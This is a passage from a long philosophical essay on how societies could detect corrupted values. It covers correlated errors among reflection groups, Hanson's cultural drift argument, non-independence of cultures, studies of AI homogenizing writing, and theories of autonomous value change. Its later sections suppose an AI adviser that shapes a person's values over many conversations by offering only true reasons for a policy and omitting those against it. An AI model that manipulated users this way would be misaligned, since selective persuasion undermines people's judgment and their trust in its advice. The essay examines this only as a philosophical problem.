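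Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already survived several million.

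Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. About half the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the points can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The students made this mistake without passing it to one another, because the 180-degree case is easy to overlook.

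Groups reflecting on monitoring could all overlook the same consideration for the same reason. For example, every group might find it easier to picture a rescued child than the conversations that people had stopped having.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and did not conclude that using several versions was useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on every test. Correlated errors do little harm when errors are rare, but nobody knows whether people reflecting on values make mistakes one time in a thousand or most of the time.

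A more serious difference is that the foundation has no answer key for values, so it can't measure r directly. Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a trusted program to compare with, and Kohli had the answers of 100 people. The foundation could test the groups on factual puzzles or forecasts to see whether they make the same errors, but groups that err independently about next year's harvest may still share a prejudice about privacy.

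### Comparing results without spreading them

If the groups meet as soon as their five years are up, comparing their conclusions could spread a bad idea. Any argument that one group shares then influences the other groups' opinions. After a week of open discussion, agreement among the ten groups may be little better evidence than one group's opinion.

Discussion is still valuable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that it usually improves people's judgments because each person hears evidence and perspectives they lacked. The foundation can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by doing them in order. It first opens all the sealed verdicts together, before anyone hears anyone else's reasons, and uses them to judge how far the groups agreed independently. It then shows the reasons to half the members of each group and keeps the other half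 isolated. If one group's argument suddenly captivates the first half, the second half can still examine other evidence about what happened without having heard that argument. They are useful for this only while they stay isolated, because hearing an argument can't be undone.

Even this is risky if an idea is so viral that merely considering it converts people. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, the 2024 memo on traps, suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic ways to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that any good value system must have a certain property, and Alice says she has found a value system with this property. Bob could ask her to prove it without telling him what the value system is, which would protect him if Alice were trying to infect him with it.

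The hard part is choosing which property to prove. A computer can check a precise condition, such as whether a set of rules ever permits punishment for a political remark. It is much harder to write down a condition that all good value systems meet and all traps fail, and people who could do that would already know much of what the groups are trying to discover. The proof could rule out some bad systems, but Bob would still have to decide whether to look at the ones that passed.

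Long isolation can also leave groups unable to understand one another. Forethought compares presenting people with the conclusions of their more reflective selves to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Ten groups might similarly develop concepts that outsiders couldn't quickly understand. If one group then rejected another's conclusion, that might only mean that its members hadn't had time to understand it.

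### What agreement would mean

Suppose all ten groups approve of monitoring. They may have found the truth, or they may all have started with too little regard for privacy or relied on the same adviser. The same viral idea may also have occurred to each group separately and taken hold because of a weakness common to human minds.

Even a modest chance of such a shared weakness can ruin unanimity as evidence. Suppose monitoring is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each group has a 70% chance of reaching the correct answer on its own. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a shared weakness makes every group approve whether monitoring is right or wrong.

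| Result | Credence that monitoring is right, if errors are independent | The same, with a 20% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups out of three approve | 93% | 68% |
| Ten groups out of ten approve | 99.98% | 53% |
| Seven groups out of ten approve | 97% | 97% |

If groups may share a weakness, unanimous approval from ten of them is weaker evidence than unanimous approval from three. Ten independent groups would all approve only about 3% of the time even if monitoring were right, so when all ten approve, the shared weakness becomes the more likely explanation. A seven-to-three majority is much better evidence in this example, because the weakness would have made the other three groups approve too. This advantage would shrink if the weakness typically affected only most of the groups.

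The foundation can test some of the explanations by varying one condition at a time. It could give half the groups a different adviser, or none, and start some groups from the values of the farming districts. If only groups with the original adviser approved, that would suggest the adviser was the cause. If groups approved under every variation, the adviser and the starting point would become less likely explanations, but a weakness in all human minds would remain possible. Adding AI groups would help only if they didn't share that weakness, and they may share it because they learned largely from human writing.

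The groups may also agree on practical questions without agreeing on values. Forethought points out that people with very different ideals value health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for almost any purpose. It expects such agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more precisely. One group might approve of monitoring because it prevents pain from violence, and another because it thinks family life should have no secrets. They would disagree once someone found a way to prevent the violence without monitoring.

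### What disagreement would mean

Suppose instead that six groups approve and four do not. If there is one correct answer about monitoring, at least one side is wrong, though the cause may be honest error rather than corruption. But if the right values for a group are whatever its own ideal reflection would lead to, ten groups may have ten different right answers. Jury theorems don't apply in that case, because they require a correct answer that is independent of the process used to find it. In Forethought's view, people could then diverge widely without making any mistakes.

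To help narrow this down, the foundation could check the sealed records for when the groups began to disagree. If the four dissenting groups had read a false report that devices were leaking recordings, the foundation could correct the report and see whether they changed their minds. If the six began to approve soon after adopting the same meditation routine, it would want to know what else the routine made people believe. If the groups agreed on the facts but weighed privacy differently, there may be no single answer, though a corruption that left no trace in the records would look the same.

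Running near-copies of a group, with similar members, the same reading and the same schedule, would also help. If five copies approved and five didn't, small accidents during reflection must be enough to decide the outcome. Nobody should then treat any one group's conclusion as what its members valued all along.

Groups may agree about what is right and still make different choices. As Forethought explains, philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, all ten groups could recognise the truth about monitoring and some might still not care. If it does, some people might avoid learning the truth because they would rather not be moved by it. The foundation should therefore ask each group both what it thinks is right and what it intends to do.

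### Trading with groups that went wrong

Even if nobody can work out which groups went wrong, the groups might still reach a compromise. The memo describes a hypothetical future civilisation that has spread into space and runs a hundred designs for reflection in different parts of the universe, of which ten end with good values and ninety end in traps. It raises the possibility that the groups might then trade so successfully that the good values end up 90% satisfied across the whole universe. The memo credits this idea to the philosopher William MacAskill.

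In a moral trade, people exchange favours to make the world better by their own standards. In an example from Forethought, Annie wants more people to recycle and Bob hates litter, so he starts recycling in return for her promise to stop littering. Both think the world is better as a result. A major advantage of such trades is that nobody has to identify the corrupted side, since each party only needs to know what it wants.

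The memo's figure is very demanding. Suppose the hundred parts of the universe are equally valuable and the good groups use their own ten perfectly. Reaching 90% overall would then require the ninety parts that trapped groups control to achieve 89% of what is possible by the good groups' standards. That could happen if the trapped groups wanted something that needed few resources or was compatible with the good groups' aims. For example, a trapped group that cared only about having the right hymn sung each morning might let people live well for the rest of the day.

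But Forethought expects little gain from trade between value systems that always want more resources and need them for very specific purposes. If each side wants to use every available star for its own purpose, neither can give up much. Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain either, since two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

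Trapped groups must also be willing to bargain. A group that considers compromise a sin will refuse, and one whose values demand converts might use the negotiations to find them. Both sides need enforceable agreements and secure control of what they own. If majority vote governed the universe, ninety trapped groups could ban whatever the other ten cared about. Forethought thinks very advanced AI might solve the enforcement problem by making unbreakable contracts.

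Threats are a harder problem. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob is worse off by his own standards whether he pays or not. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could steadily lose resources even if no threat is carried out. Forethought adds that, on moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, a small amount of carried-out threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

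Finally, the hundred designs must not all fail for the same reason. If each has a 10% chance of ending well and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 38,000. If they succeed or fail together, that chance is 90%, and if they do all fail, no good group will be left to trade.

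## Preserved cultural diversity

The foundation's ten groups would spend only five years apart, whereas existing cultures have developed partly apart for centuries. If many of these cultures survive, they might protect a society from corrupted values in three ways.

Contact with a different culture can reveal drift in a society's values. A visitor who is shocked to find a listening device in the kitchen may remind her hosts that they would once have been shocked too. This works only if some people have kept the old standard and are still in contact with those who dropped it.

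A different culture can also serve as insurance. If monitoring ruins one society, people elsewhere will still know how to live without monitoring, even if nobody learned anything from comparing the two cultures beforehand. But the other culture must be independent enough to survive the first one's failure.

Finally, selection among cultures can correct bad values if societies that hold them shrink or attract fewer imitators. This requires many cultures and large differences in how well they do. Unlike the other checks, selection doesn't require anyone to judge the values, because a culture can die out even if everyone approves of it.

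### Hanson's cultural drift argument

Robin Hanson thinks this kind of selection has largely stopped working. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes cultural evolution as natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another. Cultures change, and so do the conditions in which they can thrive, so selection must first keep things from getting worse by removing cultures that drift too far from what works. Hanson compares this to keeping a car on the road, which gets harder as the car goes faster and the road winds more.

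| What selection needs | Around 1700, according to Hanson | Today, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures under one elite world culture |
| Heavy costs for failure | War, famine and disease | Mainly low fertility, which takes centuries to matter |
| Slowly changing conditions | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
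| Little change from within | People mostly tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements try to change values |

In 1700, if a village of a thousand people adopted a ruinous custom, its neighbours soon absorbed the village. Nation-states then merged villages, often by force, into populations with a common language and market. Over the last century, according to Hanson, ambitious people around the world have come to share one set of norms. Wealth and peace have made it rare for a culture to die. Reformers have also begun changing values deliberately, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the changes help a society last.

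Hanson's argument applies only to norms that individuals can't easily vary. Anyone can try a new business method, and Hanson agrees that competition still improves such methods. But a couple who want six children face shared expectations about long education, late marriage and how much attention each child needs. Hanson concludes that norms like these now drift with little to correct them.

Hanson's *Our Big Oops* gives falling fertility as the most plausible example, and more tentatively lists mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation. In its simple projection of current trends, population would peak and decline, innovation would stop, and small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would come to dominate the world. If the Amish, who now number about 400,000, kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 410 million of them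 in 200 years and 13 billion in 300.

If Hanson is right, the society in the monitoring case can't count on a rival to expose its mistake. It is too rich to collapse quickly even if it has lost something important, and its neighbours may use the same advisers.

### What critics dispute

Survey evidence counts against the idea of a single world culture. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared how about 406,000 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread between countries in acceptance of homosexuality rose by 141%. In Australia, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

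Hanson could reply that we can infer little about elites from national averages. He distinguishes shallow variety, such as food and holidays, from deep variety, such as how people marry and raise children. Countries diverged on obedience and divorce, which are both deep. The finding weakens the claim about whole populations, though it doesn't rule out a shared elite culture. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries in the same region had become more alike, and that the growth in global differences had levelled off in the later surveys.

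Other critics think people can correct drift without waiting for a culture to fail. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that societies no longer need to go through famine to learn how to grow food, because they have science. People already know about low fertility and may find a deliberate remedy. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts the forecast of collapse, partly because research institutions and AI could sustain innovation in a smaller population. Hanson agrees that sufficiently cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing, but doubts it will arrive in time.

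This objection is strong for fertility, because anyone can count births. It is weaker when the standards people use to recognise a problem have changed. Citizens who have forgotten what private conversation was good for, for example, won't try to restore it. The same reader made an exception for problems that damage our ability to understand and correct them.

Selection also favours values that spread, whether or not they are good. One critic, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection has worked if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children. Hanson replies that people who value things about their culture have reason to prevent its replacement, as admirers of Roman culture had reason to resist its fall. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it relies on values we already hold,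 and selection can't show whether those values are right. A society that monitored everyone and crushed dissent might outlast a freer one, just as Street's creatures could leave more descendants without knowing any moral truths.

Hanson acknowledges that restoring selection by reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, and that restoring it by splitting the world into insular groups would slow innovation. He also suggests letting profit-seeking firms run more of life, including governments and the raising of children. Firms would try many arrangements and drop those that lost money, but a profitable way to raise children might still be bad for the children.

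### Competition as a check on reflection

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed a related problem in their 2021 exchange about letting AI systems compete on people's behalf. If people's resources no longer depended on how well they thought, they could devote enormous wealth to projects that nobody really liked. Christiano therefore saw competition as an important sanity check and was scared of losing it, although on balance he still favoured separating deliberation from competition. He guessed that competition might halve the losses from "easy" failures of deliberation but would prevent few of the "hard" ones.

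Dai worried that competition does much more than this. Our standards for weighing evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and other societies often adopted them because they were conquered, wanted to avoid conquest, or wanted to catch up in living standards. Perhaps very few people know how to reason well together without that pressure. Christiano spelled out the most pessimistic version of this worry, in which every group eventually goes wrong, so people must keep splitting groups and selecting among them.

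Suppose the society in the monitoring case split into ten provinces every thirty years and gave more land to the successful ones. It would need a measure of success that the advisers hadn't influenced. If it used population growth, a province could gain land because its advisers urged people to have children. If it let people move to the province they liked best, they would choose by standards the advisers had shaped.

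Competition is probably better at correcting methods of reasoning than values. An army will lose battles if it misjudges the range of its guns, whatever its officers value, but it may still win if it despises its prisoners. Christiano suggested that states could compete to be good places to live rather than fight wars. This would be less cruel, but the result would depend more on what people had come to consider a good place to live.

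### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill thought societies could learn from each other's successes and failures without starvation or conquest. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because people are fallible, they need different ways of living as well as different opinions, so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically." He called these "experiments of living" and thought Europe owed its progress to the variety of ways its people had lived.

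The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson finds such an experiment in Mill's life. His father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realised that he wouldn't. He became depressed, and reading poetry helped him recover. His upbringing had given him the theory by which he judged his life, but it didn't prevent him from being miserable.

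An experiment in monitoring might fail in a similarly noticeable way. People who approved of the devices could still become lonelier than people in a neighbouring country, and both groups could ask why. But the experiment would not reveal a corruption that left people contented, or one that made them blame their loneliness on something else.

Mill's proposal also needs cultures that are insular enough to stay different but open enough for outsiders to learn from them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that subsidising unusual communities may not preserve much variety, because their children will join the mainstream unless the communities are very insular. But if a community is that insular, outsiders may learn little about how its experiment is going.

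### When cultures agree because they copied

If people copy good ideas, as Mill hoped, later agreement between their cultures becomes harder to interpret. In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases. *Parasites and politics* explains Galton's point, now known as Galton's problem, that traits from a common source are copies of one original.

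Suppose twenty countries approve of monitoring, but fifteen copied the policy from the other five. At most five reached it independently, and even those may share a religion or an adviser. As with the reflection groups, correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent judgments. A country that studied its neighbour's results before copying the policy still adds some evidence, but one that copied only because the neighbour was rich adds very little.

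Ignoring these connections can produce meaningless correlations. For example, *Neighbours and relatives* notes that countries with more Nobel prizes also tend to have more IKEA stores, because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Even distant countries may not be independent of each other. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, point out that Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but inherited similar customs from the same Polynesian ancestors.

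Claessens and colleagues also simulated pairs of national traits with no causal link between them. When neighbouring countries strongly resembled each other, a standard analysis found a false link up to 77% of the time. They then reanalysed twelve published correlations, and half were compatible with no association after accounting for geography and shared ancestry. Only 8% of the 50 highly cited articles on cultural values that they reviewed had tried at least once to correct for such connections between countries. These results concern links between traits, but treating moral agreement among related countries as independent evidence would be the same mistake.

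Disagreement between closely related cultures can be more informative than disagreement between distant ones. If two neighbouring countries share a language, a religion and a legal tradition but only one comes to accept monitoring, those shared traits can't explain the difference. Investigators can then look for what changed in one country and not in the other.

### AI as a common source

What many people do can trace back to one AI system. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues gave 1,155 people a puzzle in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. There were five generations of players, and those after the first could learn from someone in the previous generation. In 15 of the 30 populations, the first generation included three machine players that had found the best strategy. By the last generation,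 every player in those populations had learned from a machine, directly or through other people.

In nine of those populations, people kept using the strategy throughout, and it earned them more points. The other six lost it, although they had also learned from the machines. A common source can therefore spread real knowledge, but people's agreement afterwards isn't independent evidence for it. Players could see which strategy was better because the puzzle had a score, whereas people comparing values have no such score.

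The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes their values more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and common ones included pizza and Christmas. The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. AI-generated text made up about 53% of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'.

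Agarwal and colleagues found a change in what people wrote while an AI system suggested words. They didn't test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values. They gave everyone a values questionnaire, but only to check that the two national groups differed, and the groups differed on eight of ten values.

*Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) cites research that found signs of AI editing in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024. Estimates like this, based on word counts, measure how widely people use a tool, but not whether they have adopted its priorities. *The convergence paradox* (2026) describes a study in which individual texts became more creative while the set as a whole became less varied, so each writer could reasonably feel more original.

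Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring values. The brief shift they found went in nearly the same direction with all three chatbots, mainly because people gave more weight to personal success and status. But participants' rankings of values did not become detectably more alike. If people start in different places and all move the same way, they can stay just as far apart. A check that measured only loss of diversity would miss this kind of influence. Since all the participants were American, the study can't show whether cultures are converging.

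*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) proposes a way to compare AI advice with local values in ten countries, using dilemmas about topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. It tests the advice rather than the people who receive it, so even a strong Western bias would show only that users were under pressure to change. Jackson and Medvedev's surveys can't show whether chatbots changed users' values, because they end in 2022, before most people had used one. To find out, researchers would need to follow users and non-users in several cultures for years.

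### Who bears the cost of diversity

Suppose the government in the monitoring case pays a mountain community to keep its old customs, including homes without listening devices. Outsiders can then see how people live without monitoring. But a woman there whose husband beats her has to live with the kind of privacy that may have protected abusers everywhere before the devices came.

Political theorists call people like her a minority within a minority. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, first published in 1997, Susan Moller Okin argued that protecting a group's customs often strengthens the men who control it, because they exercise much of that control at home and older men usually speak for the group. One of her examples was France, which for years quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in several wives. When reporters finally asked the wives, many said they found the arrangement unbearable.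 Okin thought that women in some patriarchal minorities might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed.

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, would leave such groups alone as long as their members are free to leave. He does not trust the state to decide which ways of life are acceptable. Mill took a similar position on Mormon polygamy, which he disliked but would not have suppressed by force as long as anyone dissatisfied could leave. Okin replied that leaving is often unrealistic for a girl who has had little schooling and married young. The woman in the mountains may have a legal right to leave but no money, no job and nobody to take her in.

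Her objection also matters to outsiders who want to use her community as a check. If the elders silence everyone who disagrees with them, a thousand people will give visitors the same opinion. A single society with many open dissenters could offer more independent judgments than several cultures that each enforce agreement.

Kukathas thinks people should be free to form and keep communities, but that no community has a right to survive if its members drift away. His view therefore doesn't support preserving cultures for their own sake. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that preserving a culture often means choosing a favoured version of it and protecting that version from change, although living cultures survive by adapting.

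A subsidy could therefore turn the mountain community into an exhibit. If tourists pay to see its weddings, families will keep the costumes and songs even after they start asking the advisers whom to marry. Hanson would call the remaining differences shallow variety. Comparing the residents with their visitors would no longer reveal much, since both would judge monitoring in much the same way. The community would also be poor insurance because it would depend on the society it was supposed to outlast.

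A government could make it easier to live differently instead of paying people to stay the same. It could require banks, schools and hospitals to serve people who refuse the advisers, and fund a refuge for anyone who wants to leave the mountains. Some old customs would probably disappear anyway, but the people who kept them would be more likely to believe in them.

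## Judging a value change by how it came about

Suppose one woman in the mountain community keeps its customs because she spent two years in the city and preferred the life she had left behind. Another keeps them because she married at fifteen and has nowhere else to go. Outsiders can see this difference in their reasons without first deciding whether the customs are good.

Judging a value by its causal history is appealing because people who disagree about the value might still agree on whether it came about in a good way. An opponent and a supporter of monitoring may never agree on how much privacy is worth, but they might agree that drugging the water supply would be a bad way to change people's minds and that an open argument with accurate figures would be a good one. Investigators can also look for evidence of drugs and lies, but they have no way to determine how much weight privacy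 should get.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate depending on the process that produced it. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns the procedures behind an institution. In each of her three examples, someone ends up loving jazz, so the value itself can't explain why the cases seem so different.

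Daniel finds jazz boring and falls asleep at a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, software that chooses what to show each user next, keeps showing Finley videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

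Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change acceptable and Elsa's objectionable. She attributes the difference to how far each person determined the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the software served the company's revenue more than Finley's curiosity, and such systems can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and think.

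Ammann offers this as a starting point and says self-determination can't be the whole story. She wants to test the idea on parenting and education, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. One reader objected that a person might have good reason to undergo a change they couldn't interrupt, and compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann took this seriously, but doubted that we know what someone's wiser future self would accept, or that there is only one such self. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow let each person back out.

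The citizens in the monitoring case look most like Finley, but the criterion is harder to apply to a whole society. Each citizen could have switched off her adviser at any time in the thirty years, but she could not have stopped the change in everyone else. By year 20, a woman without an adviser might have been raising her children among neighbours who found her secretive. So investigators would also have to ask whether any institution could have slowed the shift, and whether anyone knew enough to try.

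### Christman's conditions

Philosophers were working on similar ideas decades earlier as part of the theory of personal autonomy, or self-government. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and asks which influences leave a person's values their own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

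1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The person's self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality only requires someone to avoid obvious inconsistencies. Christman rejected the stronger requirement that there be objectively good reasons for the desire, because it would separate autonomy from the judgments real people make.

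Daniel meets all three conditions, since he was paying attention throughout. Elsa fails the second because of the drugs. Finley's result depends on a guess about how Finley would have reacted if, after a week, somebody had shown Finley a chart of what the software was doing and why. The love of jazz is Finley's own if Finley would have shrugged and gone on watching, but not if Finley would have recoiled.

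Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits a problem with such hypothetical tests, which is that irrelevant accidents could affect the answer. Finley, for example, might have recoiled only because of a headache. Christman also admits that people can value something and hate how they came to value it, as a pianist might love playing but detest a crotchety old teacher's methods. A girl who would have resisted every lesson at nine could fail the first condition, even though by forty the piano may be as much her own as anything in her life.

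### An addict and two fathers

Mele objected that a person can develop a desire autonomously and later lose control of it. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) recounts his example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study its effects. She succeeds, but later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire, and can't. Because she was autonomous in developing the desire, it would remain autonomous on Christman's original account for as long as she had it. Mele thinks she is plainly not autonomous in continuing to have it.

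Christman was willing to require that a person also be minimally rational in the present, and extended the account from desires to values and character traits. Neither change clearly helps with Alice, who reasons well about a desire she can't get rid of.

Mele's best-known contribution is the idea of bypassing. An influence bypasses people's capacities for control over their mental lives if it gives them an attitude without engaging their ability to assess, endorse or revise it. In *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, De Marco (2021) retells Mele's story of two fathers. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father and spent years making himself a better one. The other father was content to be selfish until scientists copied many of Pat's values into him while he slept and erased the values that competed with them. He woke up surprised to care more about his daughter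 than about the new car he had wanted. After thinking it over, he embraced the change wholeheartedly and took out a large loan to send her to college, as Pat did for his own daughter.

The two men now have the same parental values and would give the same reasons for them. Philosophers call such pairs psychological twins. Mele thinks that Pat takes out the loan freely and the altered father does not, and that only their pasts can explain the difference.

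Harry Frankfurt disagrees. He holds that people act freely when they identify wholeheartedly with the desire that moves them, which roughly means that they want to act on it and have no reservations about doing so. By this standard, the altered father acts freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* quotes Frankfurt accepting that a manipulator can give someone a new character and that the person is then morally responsible for acting on it. Frankfurt argues that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they arose naturally or by another person's design.

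The encyclopedia compares Frankfurt's kind of freedom to weight, which depends only on how an object is now. Mele's kind is more like sunburn. Two patches of red skin might look identical under a microscope, but only the one caused by the sun is sunburn.

Some philosophers who consider only a person's present state still hope to distinguish the twins. David Shoemaker suggests that mind-controlled people can't critically reflect on their implanted attitudes. Weimer answers that the controller needn't remove this ability. If the new values are central enough, the victim will use them to judge everything else and will seldom think of judging them. The victim then has the same problem as a group whose members have all been corrupted.

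| Case | Is the value the person's own, by Frankfurt's test? | By Christman's 1991 conditions? | By Mele's idea of bypassing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa, whom the cult made love it | Yes, if she is wholehearted | No, because the drugs inhibited her reflection | No, if she can't shed it |
| Alice, who can't shed her addiction | No, because she rejects it | Yes, because she chose to develop it | No objection, because she arranged it herself |
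| The altered father | Yes | Probably not, because his selfish self would have resisted | No |

Frankfurt's test would not help detect shared corruption, since most citizens who approve of monitoring do so wholeheartedly. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and moral responsibility, so this doesn't refute him. A citizen could be fully responsible for reporting her neighbour even if the value that led her to do it came from a source that ought to worry her.

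### What bypassing leaves out

De Marco points out that bypassing someone's judgment can't be enough on its own to make them unfree, because it happens all the time. A spike in blood sugar or indigestion, for example, can affect a decision this way. Philosophers who use the idea therefore agree that the change must also be substantial, and some require that the person had no proper opportunity to assess it. Mele's most recent condition covers only sudden and radical changes to a long-standing system of values. It was never meant to cover every kind of manipulation, so it leaves open whether a slow drift over thirty years makes someone unfree.

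Slow change gives people many opportunities to assess it. The altered father also had an opportunity, on the morning after the operation, but the attitudes that guided his assessment had been implanted. De Marco calls such cases hard and reports that no defender of bypassing has fully worked out how people in them could regain their freedom.

It is easier to see how someone could recover from a narrow manipulation. In one example, manipulators give Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane and change nothing else. She can judge this desire by her unchanged values, and if she rejects it, she can try to get rid of it or learn to resist it.

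Mele suggests that an untouched value could help in harder cases too. Suppose the altered father has always valued his own happiness above everything, and the scientists left that value alone. If he learns over the next year that his children make him happier than anything else does, a value he held before the operation now supports the ones the scientists implanted. In the monitoring case, investigators could look for people who have always hated to see children hurt and who support monitoring because they believe deaths have fallen. Their support would count in favour of the change if deaths really had fallen.

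Advisers that persuade people by talking raise a different problem. One question in the encyclopedia is whether a crafty manipulator could work through someone's critical capacities instead of bypassing them. Over thousands of conversations, an adviser might give a woman only true reasons for monitoring and leave out most of the reasons against it. She would weigh every reason she heard, so it is hard to say that anything bypassed her judgment. Mele specifies only what must not have happened, without describing what a good history would be like.

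John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a good history as one in which people come to see themselves, by appropriate means, as fair targets of praise and blame for what they do. Critics doubt that "appropriate" can exclude every skilful manipulator. Ammann's criterion gives investigators somewhat more guidance. They could ask whether the woman was able to find the missing reasons and change course, without settling whether the adviser influenced her through her judgment or bypassed it.

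Christman has since replaced the condition about resistance with one about alienation, which means judging a value negatively or recoiling from it. A value is now a person's own only if they would not be alienated from it after sustained critical reflection in light of an accurate description of how it arose. This solves the problem raised by the pianist's case, because the new condition depends on how she regards her playing now. But Weimer objects that the person's present mind determines the reaction, and a thorough manipulator will have shaped that mind. For example, the scientists could make the altered father not care that they altered him.

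### Childhood and sudden conversion

Parents give children most of their first values before the children can assess them. A two-year-old has few capacities that an influence could bypass, so asking whether an influence bypassed them doesn't help much in judging an upbringing.

Ishtiyaque Haji, whose work the encyclopedia describes, judges an upbringing partly by what it leaves the child able to do. If parents beat a child into being sweet, her sweetness isn't authentic, because the beatings gave her no understanding of why kindness matters and stunted her ability to develop further. Gentler parents also shape a child's values, but they can leave her able to question those values and act against them. By this standard, citizens who grew up with the advisers aren't automatically suspect. It would matter whether their upbringing left them able to imagine caring about privacy and to argue about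 it.

A bad childhood can affect how we judge someone even when we can't identify any lasting damage. Gary Watson wrote about Robert Harris, who murdered two boys with extreme callousness. Watson described the crime and then Harris's early life, which was almost entirely abuse, cruelty and detention. He was careful not to suggest that this past had made Harris incapable of acting responsibly, but found that knowing about it made it harder to blame him with confidence.

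Philosophers disagree about why such histories matter. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations of the intuition that victims of brainwashing are unfree. Incompatibilists, who think free will is impossible if earlier causes determine everything we do, say the victims lack ultimate control over their actions. Many of their opponents say the manipulation damaged the victims' minds. If the incompatibilists are right and earlier causes do determine everything, nobody has ultimate control, and investigators can't use history to tell good upbringings from brainwashing. The second explanation would at least give them some damage to look for. Garnett's *Freedom and indoctrination* (2015) proposes instead that ordinary indoctrination and science-fiction manipulation violate the same kind of freedom, which it calls social autonomy.

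Sudden conversions are a hard case for Ammann's criterion. A prison guard who has supported the death penalty all his life might watch an execution and within a minute oppose it. He didn't choose this change and couldn't have slowed it, but few people would call it corrupt, because what he saw bears directly on the question. He can also reconsider the next day.

The guard's ability to reconsider matters more than the speed of his conversion. In *Beyond History*, Weimer argues that people must both acquire and maintain a value autonomously. They must remain disposed and able to review it in light of new evidence, and able to give it up if they rationally judge that they should. The guard may well pass this test, while Alice fails it. Mele had proposed a similar requirement in reply to Christman, but left it out of his later theory.

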